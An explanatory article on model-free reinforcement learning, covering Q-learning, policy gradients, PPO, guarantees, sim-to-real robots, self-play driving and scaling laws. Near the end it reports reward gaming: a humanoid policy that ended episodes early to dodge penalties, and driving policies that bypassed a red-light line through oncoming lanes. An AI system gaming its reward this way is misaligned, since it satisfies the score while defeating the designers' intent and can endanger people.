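# Model-free reinforcement learning: why it scales and why its policies are hard to interpret and certify

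## What is model-free reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores later. In supervised learning, by contrast, every training example comes with a correct answer. Reinforcement learning is model-free if the agent neither starts with nor learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) contrasted this with model-based learning, in which the agent learns a model and uses it to derive a controller, and said that which approach was better was "a matter of some debate".

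Model-free methods have trained agents to play video games, move robots and improve language models. They usually produce a large neural network, and it is hard to tell from the network's weights why the agent acts as it does, or to prove what it will do. This difficulty comes from two separate choices, learning without a model and storing the result in a neural network. Banker and Mesbah (2025) distinguish the two in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Model-based Control*. They write that neural networks "amplify" problems that model-free learning already has, namely its need for a lot of experience, its unsafe behaviour during training and its limited interpretability. Starting with a problem small enough to need no network helps show which difficulties come from which choice.

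### A robot at a fork

Researchers describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and transition probabilities. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

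Suppose a cleaning robot rolls from the entrance of a corridor to a fork. A charging dock is to the left, but the floor there is wet, so if the robot turns left it reaches the dock with probability 0.95 and gets stuck with probability 0.05. The route to the right is dry and always reaches the dock, but it goes through a side passage and takes one more step. The states are the entrance, the fork, the passage, the dock and being stuck. The episode ends when the robot docks or gets stuck. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

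A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. The robot has a choice only at the fork, so there are two policies to compare, leaving aside those that choose at random. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some step onward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, and the value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. From the fork, turning left has an expected return of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Turning right earns nothing on the first step and 1 on the second, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Turning left is therefore the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, even though it strands the robot one time in twenty.

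This result depends on the discount factor. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, a discount of γ amounts to assuming that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ, and the designer has to choose γ as well as the reward. With γ = 0.99, the dry route is worth 0.99 and the optimal policy turns right, even though the floor is as wet as before. A designer who set γ to 0.9 out of habit would have unintentionally produced a robot that gets stuck.

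In real problems, unlike in an MDP, the agent often sees only part of the state. A camera image of a door, for example, may match a dozen places in a building. To compensate, designers give the policy memory. They may feed it the last few images together, or use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next.

### Learning without the probabilities

Someone who had every number in the corridor could compute the best policy without moving the robot. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

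Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for the step, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, starts with a guess at the values and repeatedly updates it using the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the true values.

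The sum needs a transition probability for every state, action and outcome, and usually nobody has them. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, puts a single observed outcome in place of the sum. After each step the agent has the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r it received and the state s′ it landed in. It uses them to change one entry of a table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

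The expression in brackets is the difference between the value estimated from this one step and the value now in the table. The learning rate η sets how much of that difference the update adds to the table value.

Suppose every entry starts at 0 and η is 0.5. The robot turns left at the fork, reaches the dock and receives a reward of 1. The episode is over, so there is no future value to add, and the entry for "left at the fork" becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5. On the next run, the robot rolls from the entrance to the fork and receives no reward, but the best entry at the fork is now 0.5. The entry for "forward at the entrance" therefore becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. The reward at the dock has now raised the entry for an earlier step that led to it.

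Murphy traces the same effect in a line of three cells with a goal at one end, a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. After one episode, only the cell beside the goal has a value, which is 1. The second episode gives the middle cell a value of 0.9, and the third gives the far cell 0.81.

The update contains no transition probabilities. The 0.95 from the Bellman equation now affects the entry only through how often the robot actually gets stuck. If a second success has raised the entry for "left" to 0.75 and the third attempt ends in a puddle, the entry drops to 0.75 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.75) = 0.375. If the learning rate shrinks suitably over time and the robot keeps trying the action, these changes average out and the entry settles at 0.95.

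That proviso matters because a robot that always took the action with the highest entry might never learn how good the other one is. A common remedy is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. Q-learning can handle this exploration because its update uses the estimated value of the best next action, whichever action the agent actually takes. It can therefore learn the optimal values from exploratory behaviour, older versions of the policy, or another system's logs. Other model-free methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by value. They estimate from sampled episodes which changes to the policy's parameters would raise the expected return (the policy gradient).

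### What counts as having a model

A model-based learner in the same corridor counts the outcomes of its actions. In the simplest version that Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) describe in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, it estimates the probability of reaching s′ from s by action a as the number of times that happened divided by the number of times it took a in s. If 190 of 200 left turns end at the dock, the estimate is 0.95. The learner then plans with its estimates, for instance by value iteration, and arrives at the same policy as the Q-learner.

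The two respond differently when something changes. Suppose the caretaker reports that the left branch is now so wet that the robot will get stuck one time in five. An engineer can change 0.95 to 0.8 in the model and plan again. Left is now worth 0.8 against 0.9 for right, so the robot turns right on its next run. The Q-table has no entry for the chance of slipping. In a corridor this small, the engineer could work out the new value by hand and overwrite the old one. But in a building with thousands of states, the change would alter the value of every route past the puddle, and the agent would have to relearn those values by driving.

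Moerland and colleagues define a model as something that gives "reversible" access to the environment's dynamics. With a model, an algorithm can query the result of any action in any state, in any order, and return to the same state as often as it needs. A model-free learner must continue from wherever its last action took it, as people do.

*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) orders algorithms by how much access to the environment they require. Q-learning only needs to sample forwards. Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries out many continuations from the current position, needs a simulator that it can reset to that position. Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. These kinds of access are also progressively harder to get, since any interaction with the real world provides forward samples, while explicit probabilities are typically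 the hardest to obtain. Model-free methods such as Q-learning are appealing partly because they require the least access.

Engineers often train robot policies in a physics simulator, which is a model of the world in the everyday sense. The training is still model-free if the learner uses the simulator as it would a real robot: it only submits an action, receives the next observation and reward, and starts afresh when the episode ends. If the algorithm sets the simulator back to compare several actions from the same state, it is planning, with the simulator as its model. "Model-free" describes what the learner uses, so the simulator may still contain a great deal of human knowledge, and the policy will reproduce any mistakes in it.

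Moerland and colleagues class AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, as model-based reinforcement learning with a known model. It searches ahead before it moves, using the rules of the game as a perfect model of how each move changes the board. It can be mistaken for a model-free system because it also learned a policy and a value function by playing against itself, and popular accounts sometimes list its predecessor AlphaGo among the successes of model-free learning. Because AlphaZero relies on a model, its results are poor evidence about how far an agent can get without one.

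The boundary between model-free and model-based reinforcement learning is not perfectly sharp. Many model-free agents train repeatedly on a replay buffer, a store of past steps. Moerland and colleagues regard this buffer as a kind of model because it records what followed each action. Banker and Mesbah want to use model-free learning to tune a policy that itself contains a model, such as a controller that predicts several steps ahead and picks its action from the predictions. Even a policy trained without a model may come to contain something like one, because a network may learn to encode regularities of its environment that help it earn reward.

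Training a language model by model-free reinforcement learning is not a contradiction, because "model" means the network itself in "language model" and a description of the environment in "model-free".

### From a table to a network

The corridor needs a table with only a few entries. A robot with ten sensors, each with 100 possible readings, must distinguish 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. No robot could visit them all, let alone often enough to estimate a value for each. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of sensors, a problem called the curse of dimensionality.

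The solution is to replace the table with a formula that has adjustable weights, today nearly always a neural network. The network takes the state as input and outputs a value for each action. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the square of the same gap as before, the difference between r + γ max Q(s′, a′) and the network's current output Q(s, a). The best-known early system of this kind, the deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015, learned to play Atari video games from small colour images of the screen and outperformed humans on a number of them.

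Updating a table changes one entry, but updating a network changes weights that all states share, so what the robot experiences in one corridor also alters its values for corridors it has never entered. These shared weights are why the method can work on large problems. They are also why nobody can list what the agent has learned, and why the proof that tabular Q-learning converges does not carry over to networks in general.

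The choice between a table and a network is independent of the choice between having a model and doing without:

| | Table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Q-learning in the corridor | DQN |
| Model-based | Transition counts with value iteration | AlphaZero |

Many criticisms of model-free learning are really about the right-hand column. The robot's Q-table is model-free, and anyone can read from it what the robot will do in every state. But the table doesn't show whether an entry of 0.9 means a certain reward one step away or a 90% chance of an immediate one. A model would keep the delay and the risk as separate numbers. Without a model, we therefore lose part of the explanation of why the policy prefers one action to another. Replacing the table with a network also removes the readable list of what the policy does.

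### Understanding, robustness and guarantees

Before people let a policy drive a vehicle or dose a patient, they tend to want several assurances that are easily confused. Interpretability is the degree to which people can tell from the policy itself what it will do and why. Robustness means performance stays acceptable under disturbances, unusual inputs or opponents. A guarantee is a statement proved to hold in every case, or with a stated probability, under listed assumptions.

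A policy can have one of these properties without the others. "Always turn left at the fork" is easy to interpret, but it fails if the left branch is flooded. A large network might handle every puddle in the building without anyone being able to explain how. A proof may cover only one narrow property of an otherwise opaque network, for example that its motor command never exceeds a limit. Guarantees can also be about robustness. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists robustness to noise and to adversarial perturbations among the properties that researchers try to prove, along with safety properties such as avoiding collisions and reachability properties such as completing the task.

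Some guarantees concern the learning process, and others concern the finished policy. The standard form for the learning process is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which Steier (2026) sets out in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. A PAC guarantee states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum after a specified number of episodes. A guarantee about the finished policy states that a particular network with fixed weights will or will not do a certain thing.

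The corridor example shows how little the robot's owner may be able to conclude from a guarantee about learning. Measured from the entrance, turning left is worth 0.855 and turning right 0.81. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, either policy satisfies the PAC guarantee, because the difference of 0.045 is smaller than ε. Yet one policy strands the robot in five runs out of a hundred and the other never does, and the guarantee doesn't specify which one training will produce.

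This happens because value is an average. The robot that sometimes gets stuck still earns 0.95 on average from the fork, but only the robot that takes the dry route is certain never to get stuck. Maximising the average can mean giving up a worst-case guarantee, as it does here.

The sharpest PAC bounds for small MDPs hold for every environment of a given size, including the worst case. They can fail, with probability at most δ, because of bad luck in training. They cover only the finished policy's average return over episodes, not its return in any single episode.

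Steier uses "average-case" only for a different measure, regret, which is the total reward an agent loses while learning. The objection to regret is that a clinical trial cannot assign a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges. That objection is fair, but the basic PAC guarantee does not protect those patients either, because it covers the policy at the end of training and not the episodes used to train it.

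*Policy Certificates* (Dann et al., 2018) explores a middle ground between the two kinds of guarantee. For each episode, its algorithms bound the current policy's return and its distance from the optimum, so that a user can step in when the bound is too weak. These bounds apply to the current policy, which is what a user cares about, but they too concern expected return. The algorithms also rely on model-based evaluation of the policy, and the paper leaves the extension to model-free learning and continuous state spaces to future work.

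Methods for checking a trained neural policy differ in how much they try to establish. In the procedure described in the verification survey, a solver takes the network and a property, and returns a counterexample, a guarantee or a map of the unsafe regions. *CORE-RL* (2026) aims for less. It calls proving the absence of errors computationally intractable for black-box neural policies, and proposes estimating the probability of reliable behaviour with high statistical confidence instead. The intractability claim better fits cases where an evaluator can only run the policy and observe its behaviour. It would be too strong for all neural policies, because solvers do prove properties of networks whose weights they can inspect, although the survey notes that this becomes harder as policies grow.

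Even a perfect solver would need more than the network to prove that the robot never gets stuck. In principle, it could check from the weights that the policy turns right at the fork. But the robot's safety also depends on the side passage being dry, which is a fact about the environment's transitions, and model-free training doesn't produce an explicit model of those.

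## Why does it work where nobody can write down a model?

A learner that never uses transition probabilities can train without anyone knowing how likely a robot's foot is to slip on gravel or how other drivers will behave at a junction. Q-learning replaces these probabilities with observed outcomes. Many of the best-known walking and driving systems instead use policy-gradient methods, in which the transition probabilities drop out of the calculation.

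### The transition terms vanish

Suppose the policy is a network with weights θ that gives each action a probability π(a | s). An episode τ is a sequence of states and actions, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its steps:

P(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The π terms come from the policy and the p terms from the environment. If G(τ) is the return of the episode, the expected return J is the sum of P(τ) G(τ) over all possible episodes. Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which to change θ so that J rises fastest. Only P(τ) depends on θ, so:

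∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) G(τ)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every possible episode. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log P = ∇P / P, so P(τ) ∇log P(τ) can take the place of ∇P(τ):

∇J = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) G(τ)

This is an average in which each episode counts in proportion to its probability, and an agent can estimate an average by running episodes. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum:

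log P(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Changing the robot's weights does not make the floor any wetter. The first and last terms don't depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, which leaves:

∇J = average over episodes of [ G(τ) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The designer has the network π and can compute its gradient exactly. As in Q-learning, the transition probabilities affect learning only through what the agent experiences. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the first algorithm built on this formula, in 1992.

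The algorithm multiplies the gradient by the return G(τ) but never differentiates the return, so the reward can be any number someone can assign to an outcome. It can be a score that jumps between values, such as 1 for docking and 0 for getting stuck, a count of collisions, or a pass or fail from a program that checks an answer.

### Noise and baselines

Each episode gives only a rough estimate of the gradient. At the fork in the corridor, suppose returns are counted from the fork with a discount of 0.9. The policy has a single weight θ, and the probability of a left turn rises with θ according to the logistic function. If both turns start equally likely, ∇log π is 0.5 for a left turn and −0.5 for a right turn.

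A run that turns left and docks contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the estimate. A run that turns left and gets stuck contributes 0, and a run that turns right contributes −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45. The average contribution is 0.0125, which is positive and so correctly favours the left turn. But single contributions are up to forty times that size, so the robot needs about 1,400 runs before the typical error of its estimate is as small as the gradient.

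The algorithm can reduce this noise with a baseline: it subtracts the expected return, here 0.925, from each actual return before multiplying. The three contributions become 0.0375, −0.4625 and 0.0125. Their average is still 0.0125, because subtracting a constant changes the left-turn and right-turn contributions by amounts that cancel. The robot now needs about 38 runs instead of 1,400.

In larger problems, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each state, and this prediction serves as the baseline. An action's advantage, A, is estimated by how much better the action turns out than the critic predicted. GRPO, a variant common in language-model training, has no critic and uses the average score of several attempts at the same prompt as the baseline.

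### Limiting each update

The formula holds only for episodes that the current policy produced, so strictly, an agent should collect a batch of experience, update its weights once and discard the batch. Reusing the batch for several updates would require less experience, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that this often led to "destructively large policy updates". They introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to address this problem.

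PPO computes the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the batch. For each sampled action it then maximises:

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and turned out better than expected. The objective rises as the new policy makes the action more likely, but it stops rising at 0.6, so that sample doesn't push the probability any higher. If the action turned out worse than expected, the objective rises as the probability falls, and stops rising at 0.4. Taking the minimum keeps the penalty when an update has moved a probability the wrong way. Clipping isn't a hard limit, because other samples can still push the probability past 0.6.

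An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, constrained how far the policy could move, but it needed more complicated second-order calculations. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that PPO's clipping approximates that constraint with less computation. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at 0.8 and 1.2, and −0.39 without clipping. The unclipped version averaged worse than a random policy because it did extremely badly on one task.

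### No planner to exploit a wrong model

When a model is learned from data, its errors can compound over many predictions, a risk that model-free learning partly avoids. If a model predicts the wrong next state 1% of the time, its chance of getting 100 predictions in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) warns that predicted and real movements can diverge quickly after physical contact, even if the model's one-step error is small.

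A planner also tends to find the errors that make the model too optimistic, because it looks for the actions with the highest predicted return. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as a reversal, in which the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that if the planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, reversals exist for every model unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same.

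It also calculates how large the reversals can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective number of steps that count, and let d be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes at any step. Rearranging the paper's formula gives the largest possible reversal:

H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/d)

With a discount of 0.99, H is 100 and the highest possible return is also 100. If d is 1%, the formula gives 49.7. In the worst case, policy A can score almost 50 points higher than policy B in the model when B is really almost 50 points better. With a discount of 0.9, the largest reversal is only 0.8 out of a possible 10, so its size depends heavily on how far ahead the planner looks.

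A model-free learner judges a policy by the returns the environment actually gave. Q-learning has a milder form of the problem, because taking the maximum over its value estimates favors those that are too high by chance. But when the agent acts on an overestimate, the real outcomes lower the estimate.

The worst case isn't typical, and model-based methods can avoid it by collecting fresh data where their plans went wrong, or by using the model only for short stretches that start from states the agent has really visited. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) tried short stretches on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that a policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated. The policy did not seem to exploit the model's errors at all. An extension that Murphy describes in *Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the length of these stretches to the model's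 uncertainty. Compounding error is therefore a good reason not to plan far ahead with a learned model, but only a weak reason not to learn one.

Model-free learning also has this problem when it takes place in a simulator, because the simulator's mistakes carry over into the policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats the gap between simulation and reality as the same failure.

### Fast decisions and parallel practice

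A model-free policy chooses an action with one pass through its network because the heavy computation happens during training, whereas a planner has to search again for each new decision. A walking robot that issues 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each, which leaves little time for a search.

Training is also faster when each decision takes little computation, because a single graphics processor (GPU) can run thousands of simulated robots and their shared policy at once. Each robot adds samples to the gradient estimate, and averaging over more samples reduces the estimate's noise.

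In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, this way. They ran 4,096 simulated copies on one GPU and used PPO. Simulated robots that crossed their patch of terrain moved on to steeper slopes or higher steps, and those that made little progress went back to easier ones. Training used 1,500 batches with 24 steps per robot in each, or about 147 million steps. This amounted to 34 days of robot time but took less than 20 minutes. A policy for flat ground took under four minutes. Comparable earlier projects had needed between 12 and 120 hours.

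Parallel simulation helped only up to a point. When Rudin and colleagues added robots but kept the batch the same size, each robot contributed a shorter stretch of movement. Once the stretches fell below about half a second, the algorithm struggled to learn which actions led to which rewards.

### From simulation to real robots

Engineers can write down most of the physics of a walking robot, but they don't know exactly how slippery the floor will be, how the motors will respond or how noisy the sensors are. Domain randomisation deals with this by varying these quantities from one simulated robot to the next. A gait that works only at one level of friction earns a poor average return, so training favours gaits that work across the whole range. The designers hope that the real robot's conditions fall within that range.

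Rudin and colleagues randomised ground friction, added sensor noise based on measurements from the real robot, and pushed the simulated robots every ten seconds. ANYmal's motors were too complex to simulate from equations, so the researchers used a neural network to predict the torques. The policy itself used no model, but the simulator it trained in included this learned model of the motors. The policy climbed and descended stairs on the real ANYmal without further training. But the robot's map of the terrain was worse than the simulated one, especially at high speed, so the researchers limited the commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second.

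Humanoids are harder to balance and have more joints to control. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one consumer GPU. They varied mass, friction, motor settings and the delay before actions took effect, and they pushed the robots. Instead of PPO, they used two model-free algorithms that, like Q-learning, can reuse data from older versions of the policy. These learned faster than PPO, which struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds. With more GPUs, the same approach produced policies that copy recorded human movements, and a real G1 danced for more than two minutes. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports similar transfers to the G1, including a sequence in which the robot squats, carries something and squats again.

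In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-metre humanoid to sprint, using PPO in parallel simulation with randomised friction, motors and mass. They then put the policy on the real robot unchanged. The robot ran a timed 100 metres in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second. In fast corners it leaned its trunk inwards by more than 25 degrees, although the reward had no term for leaning.

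The robotics company Figure trained one network in simulation and ran it on ten of its humanoids without adjusting it for any of them. Figure acknowledges in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that such a policy is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots. Training doesn't guarantee even that, because it only optimises average performance across them.

### Learning to drive among copies

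Realistic traffic needs drivers who react to what the car does, and randomising friction and mass doesn't produce them. Researchers have scripted simulated drivers by hand or replayed recordings of real ones, but a recorded driver doesn't brake when the car does something new. In self-play, the other drivers are copies of the agent. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does. Self-play had already produced strong programs for Go and the video game Dota.

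Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) applied it to driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. One network of six million parameters controlled them all, from lorries to pedestrians. To vary the traffic, the researchers gave each agent its own vehicle dimensions and its own reward weights for collisions, red lights and comfort. Each agent could see its own weights but not those of others, so it had to cope with cautious and reckless drivers without knowing which was which.

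Training used PPO and took under ten days. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, at less than $5 per million kilometres, so the whole run cost less than about $8,000. Most of this experience was uneventful, so the algorithm discarded up to 80% of the samples because their actions had turned out almost as well as the critic predicted.

The finished policy used no search, yet it changed its route when the researchers placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead. It beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any human driving. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into it or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

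They also report an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents. This figure is weaker evidence of safety than the benchmarks, because it comes from Gigaflow itself, with every road user running the same policy and set to prioritise safety. Copies of one policy can develop habits that work among themselves but surprise people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns more generally that self-play policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. Gigaflow's good results among replayed and rule-based traffic don't rule this out, because neither kind of traffic responds as a person would. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that they worked only in simulation and largely left out the problem of perceiving the road through cameras and other sensors.

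Variety in the simulated world seems to matter as much for driving as for walking. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play policies trained on ten maps caused collisions in 42.8% of tests among rule-based traffic, compared with 3.2% for policies trained on 10,000 maps. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the ten-map training reduced the rate only to 33.1%.

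Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu in Estonia. They trained two networks of different design, and both did much worse than Gigaflow on CARLA's standard test routes:

| System | Parameters | Simulated driving | Share of route completed | Driving score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
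| Gigaflow | 6 million | 9,500 years | 97% | 93 |
| Tartu, Deep Sets network | 596,000 | 630 years | 56% | 30 |
| Tartu, Transformer network | 638,000 | 57 years | 84% | 29 |

The comparison doesn't isolate one cause, because the Tartu group changed the map, the network and the amount of training together. Their result on transfer between simulators is clearer. During training, they multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator where cars respond to the controls in a more complicated way. A policy can thus depend so closely on the details of its training simulator that it fails in another one.

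### When trials are costly or success is hard to score

The walking and driving projects had two advantages in common. Failures in simulation cost almost nothing, and a program could score every attempt.

When trials aren't fast and safe, the amount of experience required becomes prohibitive. A single real ANYmal would have to walk for 34 days without a break to match its simulated training, and it would fall many times. After 100 million steps, or about a year of driving, Gigaflow's agents still left their lanes and crashed in a test with a blocked motorway. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) warned that extensive trial and error can damage real robots. They developed a model-free algorithm that needed only a modest number of trials on the Minitaur, a real four-legged robot. Learning on hardware is therefore possible, but not with methods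 that rely on billions of attempts.

Designing a reward can be difficult even when trials are easy to run. Huang and colleagues first rewarded their sprinting robot for turning at the commanded rate. But above about 4 metres per second a runner's torso twists with every stride, so the reward penalised normal running, and the policy either slowed down or stopped turning. They replaced it with a reward for moving in the right direction. Another part of the reward, for how closely the gait resembled reference movements, could be negative, so the policy learned to end episodes early to collect fewer penalties. The researchers corrected this by changing the formula to rule out negative values.

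The Tartu drivers show how a score can miss what people care about. Their reward penalised crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some policies steered around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the rest came from CARLA's broader definition, which also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The reward contained nothing about stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish them from yield signs, so the policies learned to give way when another car was coming and otherwise drove through. In 14% of the stop-sign violations, they also failed to give way, creating a dangerous situation.

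Rewards also don't transfer cleanly between algorithms. *FastTD3* (2025) reports that PPO and a competing model-free method produced clearly different gaits from the same reward. Designers usually discover such problems only by training a policy and watching what it does. Seo and colleagues describe the usual cycle for robots as training in simulation, trying the policy on hardware, fixing the simulator and training again. When a run takes 15 minutes, a team can try many versions in a day. With a ten-day run like Gigaflow's, each mistake in the reward can delay the work by more than a week.

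## How do results grow with compute?

Before starting a ten-day training run, a team wants to know how good the policy will be and how large to make its network. Engineers who train language models answer such questions with scaling laws, formulas they fit to small runs and extrapolate to large ones. Results are harder to predict in reinforcement learning because the agent gathers its own data, which change as the policy improves. The designer also chooses how to define the reward, and it may not rise smoothly as the agent learns.

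### Rating agents against each other

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions for an actor-critic method, which trains a policy together with a critic. They used two games that generate new levels automatically. Starpilot is a side-scrolling space shooter, and Craftax is a survival game with 65 achievements in four classes of difficulty. Harder achievements earn more reward.

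This reward scheme makes average return hard to extrapolate. An agent may practise for a long time with little change in its score, then gain a lot once it reaches a new part of the game. When Zheng and colleagues plotted average return in Craftax against the logarithm of compute, a straight line didn't fit even the small runs. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the small runs well but predicted larger runs poorly.

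They therefore used Elo, the chess rating system. The agents never meet in the game, so the researchers ran each one on the same 1,024 levels and compared their returns in pairs. The agent with the higher return on a level won that comparison, and a tie counted as half a win for each. The researchers calculated the ratings that best fit the win rates and set a random policy's rating to zero. On the usual Elo scale, an agent rated E points above another wins a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−E/400)) of their comparisons.

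Zheng and colleagues measured compute in FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations that training performs. At each budget they trained networks of several sizes, with ten runs per size, and estimated the best rating that the budget could buy. In Craftax, budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs gave this law:

Elo = 223.86 × log₁₀(compute) − 1987

Ten times the compute adds about 224 points. Since 10^(−224/400) is about 0.275, the agent with more training wins about 78% of comparisons (1/1.275). In Starpilot, the gain is 241 points, which means winning about 80% of comparisons.

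The researchers then tested the laws at ten and a hundred times the largest budget they had used for fitting:

| Game | Predicted Elo, 10× | Best Elo, 10× | Predicted Elo, 100× | Achieved Elo, 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1,152 | 1,111 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 2,043 | 2,088 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At a hundred times the compute, both predictions were about 80 points too high. An agent as good as predicted would have beaten the real one in about 61% of comparisons. The error is small for such a long extrapolation, but scores in Craftax may be flattening somewhat. The network of the size the law recommended scored 2,063 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 2,186 at 10¹⁹, a gain of 123 points instead of 224. A single step is not enough evidence to tell a slowdown from noise.

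A second law predicted the best network size. With ten times the compute, the network should do about 2.7 times as much computation per frame, which leaves enough compute to train on 3.7 times as many frames. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the predicted size was 3% too large in Craftax and 31% too large in Starpilot, but the Starpilot error lowered performance by only 8 Elo points.

The largest Craftax run earned 54.0% of the maximum reward, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published agent. It used 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent used 4 billion. The result is good evidence that a simple model-free method keeps improving when experience is easy to generate, but it is weak evidence of how well the method uses each frame.

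Elo also doesn't measure how large the differences in score are. An agent that scores one point more than its rival on every level wins every comparison, and so does an agent that scores ten times as much. If a delivery robot's new policy wins 78% of comparisons, the owner still doesn't know how often the robot will hit something. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is less informative when the reward has a practical meaning.

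### When skills compete

Although the overall trend in Craftax was smooth, the ranking of two network sizes changed twice as compute grew. The larger network did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, the smaller one did better at three times that budget, and the larger one was ahead again at 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues think a detail of the game caused this. On most levels, the agent must defeat eight enemies to open the door to the next level, but on the first level the door is always open, so fighting earns reward but isn't necessary. Fighting is easier than reaching the door, so the agent learns it first. When the agent later learns to go through the door, it stops fighting. Swapping one skill for another takes no extra capacity, and the smaller network trains on more frames for the same compute. The achievements that agents unlocked during training fit this explanation.

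The researchers connect the reversal to a problem that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had described. It arises when skills compete for the same weights and the agent learns a skill slowly if it rarely succeeds at it. The paper's smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities that the policy acts correctly in the first and second situation. The policy gradient for the first skill is proportional to J₁(1 − J₁), because an agent that rarely tries the right action is rarely rewarded for it. In supervised learning the factor is only 1 − J₁, because each training example supplies the right action. If J₁ is 0.01, the factors are 0.0099 and 0.99, so the supervised learner's gradient is a hundred times as large.

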